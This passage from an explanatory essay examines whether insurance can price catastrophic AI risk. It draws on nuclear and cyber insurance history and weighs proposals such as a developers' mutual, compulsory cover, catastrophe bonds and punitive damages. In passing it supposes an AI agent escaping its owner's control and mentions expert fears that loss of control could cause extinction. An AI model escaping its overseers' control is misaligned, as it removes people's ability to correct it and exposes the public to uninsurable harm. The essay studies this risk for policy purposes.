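| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Yes, about ten a year | No, there are no past cases |
| Moral hazard and adverse selection are limited | Partly, through tests and deductibles | Doubtful, since developers know more than insurers |
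| The premium is affordable | Yes | Unknown |
| The policy limit is high enough | Yes | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Yes | Disputed, since it could make developers less careful |
| The law allows cover | Yes | Probably, but who would be liable is unclear |

Trout and colleagues treat insurability as a matter of degree. In their own list of criteria, they add that a loss should have a definite time, place, amount and cause. An insurer could learn from the airline's logs when the agent paid a refund and how much it was. After a pandemic, though, investigators might never find out which AI system the terrorists used, or whether they could have succeeded without it.

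### Firms that could never pay for the disaster

Trout uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for a firm whose assets are too small to cover what it might owe. Such a firm has less reason to be careful, even without insurance, because it can't lose more than it has.

A developer with $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage would create expected damage of $2 billion a year. Its own expected loss would be only $100 million a year, because it cannot lose more than its assets. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save society $1 billion a year but the developer only $50 million, so the developer would lose money by adopting it. A start-up with $50 million in assets and the same chance of disaster would expect to lose just $50,000 a year.

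These firms also have little reason to buy insurance against the disaster. Full cover would cost the large developer at least $2 billion a year, 20 times what it expects to lose if uninsured. A smaller policy would be even less useful. If the developer bought $20 billion of cover, the most that Trout thinks is available, a $2 trillion disaster would still bankrupt it and the payout would go to the victims.

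Weak demand for catastrophe cover is therefore poor evidence that developers think catastrophes are unlikely. Developers have even less reason to buy it if they expect the government to rescue them or compensate their victims. Trout argues that insurance could make judgment-proof firms more careful, but that the government would have to require them to buy it.

### Claims that nobody could collect

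Insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $20 billion that promises to pay $100 billion after a disaster with a 0.1 per cent annual chance has an expected liability of $100 million a year. Its owners expect to pay only $20 million a year, because the insurer would fail before paying the rest. Competition could push the premium well below the expected liability. The usual rule that insurers hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the disaster is a 1-in-1,000-year event.

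Customers may realise that a cheap policy won't pay. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) shows that when customers know they would all claim at once, demand can fall as the price falls, at least when the price is low. A likely reason is that lower premiums leave the insurer with less money to pay everyone. The market can then collapse and not recover, even without the very heavy-tailed losses that Ibragimov and colleagues studied.

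Some disasters would leave nobody to collect a claim. Trout and colleagues note that some experts think losing control of advanced AI could lead to human extinction, which no institution can insure. An insurer that sold a policy against extinction would never have to pay a claim, so it could charge any price without losing money, however likely extinction was. The same would be partly true of a disaster that closed the courts and banks for years.

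Trout and colleagues suggest insuring smaller disasters that are correlated with extinction. For example, an insurer could cover $1 billion of damage by an AI agent that had escaped its owner's control, which would give the insurer a financial reason to help prevent such escapes. However, estimating the risk of extinction from the premium would also require knowing what share of escapes would end in extinction, and there is no evidence from which to calculate that share.

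### Whether a crude price is better than none

If nobody charges a developer for the risk of catastrophe, the developer in effect faces a price of zero, and even a crude price could be more accurate than that. Trout and colleagues argue that it is never too early for insurers to start pricing in risk. Weitzman similarly objects to economists who treat a small, uncertain probability as zero.

Even a crude price can change behaviour. An insurer might charge a developer $40 million a year without a certain safeguard and $10 million with it. If the safeguard costs $12 million a year, the developer saves $18 million by adopting it. The developer would still adopt it if the insurer halved or doubled both premiums, so the insurer can misjudge the overall risk by a factor of two in either direction and get the same result. At a quarter of the original premiums, the discount would be only $7.5 million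 and the developer would do without the safeguard.

This reduces risk only if the insurer rewards the right safeguard. If the insurer gives the $30 million discount for a long safety report, the developer will write the report and may put off more useful work. The developer must also be unable to go uninsured, since a judgment-proof firm would otherwise prefer that to paying the premium.

A crude price can also give false reassurance. A regulator might see a $10 million premium and conclude that the developer's expected damage is below $10 million a year, even though the policy's limit excludes nearly all the damage from a catastrophe. Without a policy, the regulator would at least know that nobody had estimated the risk.

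## What nuclear and cyber insurance suggest about insuring AI catastrophes

A rough price for AI catastrophes would be easier to trust if insurers had accurately priced the risks of other new technologies before many losses occurred. Nuclear power and computer networks are the closest precedents. Trout reviews insurers' record on both and concludes that they price a risk fairly well once they recognise it, even with little data. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and AIUC did not fund it.

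### Nuclear premiums before Three Mile Island

US electricity companies at first largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability to $560 million per accident. Private insurers formed pools to cover the first $60 million, and the government covered the other $500 million at low rates. The insurers had to set premiums with almost no accidents to learn from.

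Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, works backwards from those premiums to the accident rate they implied, using a method that the insurance regulator Herbert Denenberg presented at a 1973 hearing. At that time, insurers charged $1,625 a year for each million dollars of cover between $20 million and $40 million. If 58 per cent of the premium was for claims, the implied yearly chance of a loss that large was

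0.58 × $1,625 ÷ $1 million ≈ 1 in 1,060.

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage, and the insurers settled claims for $25 million. US reactors had by then operated for about 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), so the observed rate was one such accident per 500 reactor-years. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which traced possible chains of equipment failure, implied a rate of one per 33,000 reactor-years for an accident that expensive. The insurers had underestimated the rate by a factor of two, and the government had underestimated it by a factor of 66.

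This is the best evidence that insurers can price a new technology early, because they set the premiums before the accident. But by a standard calculation, one accident in 500 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. That counts against the government's figure but can't show that the insurers' figure was right to within a factor of two.

The cost of the accident also grew. The pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last case ended in 2003, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. For losses above $40 million, the insurers charged $1,000 per million, which implies a rate of 1 in 1,700. On that basis, they underestimated the rate by a factor of more than three.

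The $1,000 may have been a minimum price rather than an estimate of risk. Insurers charged the same rate from $40 million up to their $95 million limit, although larger accidents should be rarer. Wood reports that the pools' general manager said no company would tie up its money for less. With that minimum, the calculation would give 1 in 1,700 even if every underwriter believed the odds were 1 in 100,000.

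Like the insurers, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed nuclear power, doubted the government's figures. It had suggested corrections that raised them by a factor of about 60. Wood thinks the accident supports the group's estimates even more strongly than the insurers', and the group had no financial stake in being right.

### The estimate of 1 in 400

Trout relies on a later calculation from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which concluded from that year's premiums that commercial insurers expected a severe accident about once in 400 reactor-years, with extreme estimates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750. Trout compares this with the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 for a melted core, and writes that a 1992 analysis of accident data showed that the insurers were more accurate.

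However, insurers set the 1981 premiums after Three Mile Island. By then there had been one such accident in 517 reactor-years, so they could have come close to 1 in 400 by counting. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) doesn't compare anyone's estimate with the insurers' either. It reports that the risk had fallen since the 1970s and warns that the absolute frequency has "large uncertainties".

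A study of near-accidents from 1969 to 1979 provides a more direct check. It put the frequency of severe core damage as high as 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 220, according to an NRC notice (1982). The nuclear industry's reviewers replied that this was 30 times too high, according to an NRC letter (1983), which would make the rate about 1 in 6,700. The insurers' 1 in 400 is a little over half the study's upper figure and about 17 times the reviewers' rate. The study and the reviewers disagree partly because the reviewers gave credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island.

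Chernick and colleagues also found that some premiums are much harder to interpret than others. Electricity companies owned two of the insurance pools. One of these pools could demand up to 14 times the annual premium from its members after an accident, and it refunded unused money after a good year. Its premium was consistent with odds anywhere from 1 in 277 to 1 in 2,173, depending on how much it planned to rely on those later payments.

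### What made nuclear power insurable

The insurers could afford to misjudge the risk. In 1980, the commercial pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), could lose at most $460 million in one accident, and it had reinsured half of that abroad. Chernick and colleagues calculated that the remaining $230 million was about 4 per cent of a year's profits for the member companies they checked. Many members barely mentioned Three Mile Island in their annual reports for 1979.

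ANI also inspects the plants. Its nuclear engineers give each site an engineering rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry keeps mostly private, so the inspectors seem able to tell better plants from worse ones. But in the period Chernick and colleagues studied, liability premiums differed mainly because of reactor size and the people and property nearby, which determine how much damage an accident would do rather than how likely it is.

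There is less evidence that insurers made reactors safer. Taylor credits the improvement since the 1970s to rules introduced after Three Mile Island, such as those on backup cooling and control rooms, and to the industry's own programmes. He accepts that nobody can measure how much each contributed, and he doesn't mention insurers.

The law made the risk simpler to price. Price-Anderson directs claims to the plant's operator, and all ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers know which policies will have to pay. With silent AI exposure, they don't. Nuclear limits have also stayed low, and after inflation ANI's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957. It is now $500 million per site, and the average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22 per cent of the limit. ANI must therefore think that the yearly chance of a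 full payout is below about 1 in 450. The premium does not show how far the losses from an accident could exceed $500 million.

### Cyber insurance through the ransomware surge

Cyber insurers have many more claims to learn from, but their risk changes faster. Trout judges them by their loss ratios and considers 40 to 60 per cent a normal target. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses, and NotPetya caused about $3 billion. The cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4 per cent, which Trout takes as a sign that they had allowed for such events.

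By his own standard, a ratio below 40 per cent suggests that premiums were too high. Cyber loss ratios also leave out much of the loss from NotPetya, because some of the largest claims went to property insurers. The drug company Merck alone sought $1.4 billion under its property policies.

Results varied moderately between insurers. Among those writing the largest and most complex cyber policies from 2015 to 2017, only about 5 per cent had loss ratios above 100 per cent. These insurers rarely exceeded 130 per cent and typically recovered within two years. No insurer's pricing was wrong by a factor of ten, but none faced a failure that hit most of its clients at once, and exclusions and low limits kept many of the largest losses out of the figures.

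Then ransomware claims surged. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers had not anticipated the spike in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Trout attributes a sharp rise in loss ratios in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when staff worked from home on poorly secured computers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the spike Schwarcz and Wolff describe began in 2019, before the pandemic.

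Loss ratios have since returned to their earlier levels. Trout counts this in the insurers' favour, but it is weak evidence of foresight, because insurers can lower the ratio by raising premiums after a bad forecast. For example, an insurer might collect $100 million in premiums, expect $50 million in claims and have to pay $100 million. If it then doubles its premiums and claims stay at $100 million, its loss ratio returns to the 50 per cent it had targeted, even though its original forecast was only half the actual claims. Cyber insurers can make this correction quickly after a bad year, provided they survive it, because their policies usually last only a year. Insurers might not survive a first AI catastrophe to do the same.

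Insurers also distinguish poorly between clients, which the totals don't show. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers rely mostly on long questionnaires, which miss how a company has set up its safeguards. A firm that requires a second login step for email but not for its administrators' accounts can truthfully tick the box for multi-factor authentication. Brokers and clients resist closer inspection, so premiums depend mostly on revenue and industry, and a company that improves its security may not get a lower premium. Insurers don't always learn from claims either, because the lawyers they send to manage an incident sometimes prefer that nobody record which safeguards were in place, in case the record turns up in a lawsuit.

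Trout sums up the history by saying that insurers price "known unknowns" competently but miss "unknown unknowns". Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The distinction is easier to draw in hindsight. Insurers knew about pandemics, and life insurers had modelled them, but business interruption insurers didn't foresee long lockdowns. A widely recognised AI danger could likewise cause catastrophic losses in a way that nobody has modelled.

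### The argument over a specialised insurer

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat cyber insurers' experience, because companies don't have to report most AI incidents, insurers lack the experts to inspect complex systems, and there is little agreement on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to model. For other risks, they think insurers will help clients limit their liability, for example by bringing in lawyers early, without making the systems much safer. They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents, which would eventually give insurers better data too.

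Trout accepts much of this but replies that a government agency would lack the same knowledge, and that insurers can demand specific safeguards even when they can't price them. A crude premium based on the scale of a developer's business could also discourage the developer from expanding too fast, even if the premium didn't reward careful work.

Trout's main proposal is for the few companies developing the most capable AI to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own. It would cover only named catastrophes. He notes that most success stories about insurers reducing losses involve mutuals. The members could lend the mutual engineers, as nuclear companies do with their own safety body. With no competitors, the mutual would also keep the benefit of its safety research, whereas an ordinary insurer that makes a client safer may lose that client to a cheaper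 rival.

This answers the objection about missing expertise better than the one about missing data. It would also work less well if courts judged developers by whether they took reasonable care, because courts often measure care against normal industry practice. An insurer of the whole industry could then save money by keeping standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

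### How closely AI resembles each precedent

| | Nuclear power | Cyber | The most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow, since a reactor runs for decades | Fast, as attackers adapt | Fast, as developers release new models |
| Insured parties | 95 reactors in the US scheme | Companies in every industry | A handful of developers |
| Attackers | A minor part of the risk | The main cause of claims | One cause among several |
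| Who is liable | The operator, by law | Depends on the contract and the claim | Unsettled between developer, business and user |
| Visibility of losses | High | Often low | Often low |

AI developers resemble nuclear operators mainly in their small number and the damage they could cause. AI is closer to cyber in its speed of change, its attackers and its hidden losses, and insurers have been worse at judging individual clients in cyber than in nuclear. A reactor can be much the same a year after an inspection, while an AI developer might by then have a different model with new tools and ten times as many users.

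Having few members also slows learning. The nuclear insurers had 517 reactor-years of experience by early 1981. A mutual with five developers would need about a century to collect as many developer-years. It could gain experience faster only by counting smaller units, such as individual deployments, but those may all fail together.

Most US nuclear operators of that era supplied separate regions, so one could share a safety lesson without losing customers. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. An engineer on loan to the mutual would see a rival's unreleased models, so the rival might limit what it shows. The mutual could hire its own permanent inspectors, as ANI does, but it would have to recruit them away from the developers.

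### Who would set the price of the largest losses

No compulsory insurance or government backstop for AI catastrophes appears to have become law by December 2026. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but doesn't focus on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

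The main proposals would produce very different kinds of price:

| Proposal | Who sets the price | Main information | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | The developers' own insurer | Members' tests, incidents and engineers | An estimate, blurred by payments after a loss |
| Compulsory cover | Insurers, once lawmakers choose the limit | What insurers can make developers disclose | An estimate up to the limit, plus a large charge for uncertainty |
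| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | A model of the event, and returns on other bonds | An estimate plus the return investors want |
| Layered backstop | Insurers for the bottom layer, lawmakers above it | Inspections below, budgets and negotiation above | Mostly a political choice |
| Punitive damages | Judges and juries | Expert evidence about a related accident | An estimate made in court |

Trout would combine compulsory cover with a mutual insurer. Each leading developer would have to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Cover from a developer's own captive insurer would not count. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool, which would probably charge more than the mutual.

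Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. He expects no offers much above $500 million. A 10 per cent rate probably reflects insurers' reluctance to take the business rather than an expectation of a full payout every ten years.

A mutual could charge less, but it would start with very little money. Suppose it has five members, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $2 billion claim. The expected loss is $100 million a year, or $20 million per member. At that rate, the mutual would need 20 years to save enough for one claim, and there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one claim in that time. It would have to buy reinsurance or collect $400 million from each member after a disaster. If it collected afterwards, its annual premiums would be as hard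 to interpret as those of the nuclear companies' own pools.

Lawmakers would also have to define who must buy insurance. Doane (2021), in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress*, describes a gap in the nuclear rules: a plant with several reactors below 100 megawatts each needs only the bottom layer of insurance, even if together they produce as much power as a large reactor. A rule that applied only to AI models above a certain size could leave the same gap for a developer running many smaller ones.

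Investors who buy a catastrophe bond lend money that is held in a trust. They earn interest, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster occurs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used such bonds for earthquake risk. Because the money is already in the trust, the payout doesn't depend on whether an insurer survives. The bond's market price can change daily. If investors wanted 8 per cent a year above a safe return, they would presumably think the annual chance of losing everything was below about 8 per cent.

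Investors would know no more about AI than insurers do, however, and the contract would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely enough to settle a dispute. Investors might also charge extra because an AI disaster could bring down the value of their other assets at the same time. Chernick and colleagues saw little reason for such a charge in nuclear insurance, because a reactor accident was unlikely to coincide with a general economic slump.

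*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) traces how Price-Anderson developed into a layered partnership between government, insurers and power companies. The first $500 million comes from ANI. Above that, every operator pays an equal share of the damage, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion. A further 5 per cent surcharge brings the total to just over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more, and the law doesn't say where the money would come from.

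Only the premium for ANI's layer depends on the individual plant. The $158 million is the same however safe the reactor is, and operators pay it only after an accident, though it does give each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. To raise $15 billion in the same way, five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each, and the one responsible might be bankrupt. The money could also come slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly maximum of $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

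If the government sold cover for the top layer, it could try to charge each developer according to its risk. Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help with this but says they need considerable work. A flat fee would be simpler. The US oil spill fund, for instance, raises most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, but Trout expects such funds to do nothing to make companies more careful. The government charged little for its original $500 million of nuclear cover because Congress wanted the industry to grow, and the price was never meant to reflect the danger.

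The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to charge AI developers for the risk of disasters too large to insure. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could have been much worse, a court would add damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Suppose a system creates $10 million a year of expected uninsurable harm and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. Punitive damages of $1 billion per accident would make the developer's expected payments equal to the expected harm.

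The court would need both numbers. If its experts put the expected harm at $100 million, the award would rise to $10 billion, and a trial after a frightening accident isn't an ideal place to estimate a tiny probability. Insurers might price the chance of such awards, but some US states, including California, don't allow insurance for punitive damages. The proposal would also be hard to combine with a scheme like Price-Anderson, which restricts punitive damages. US courts have disagreed about whether that restriction applies to every nuclear case or only to those where the government would have to pay, and Doane asks Congress to settle the question.
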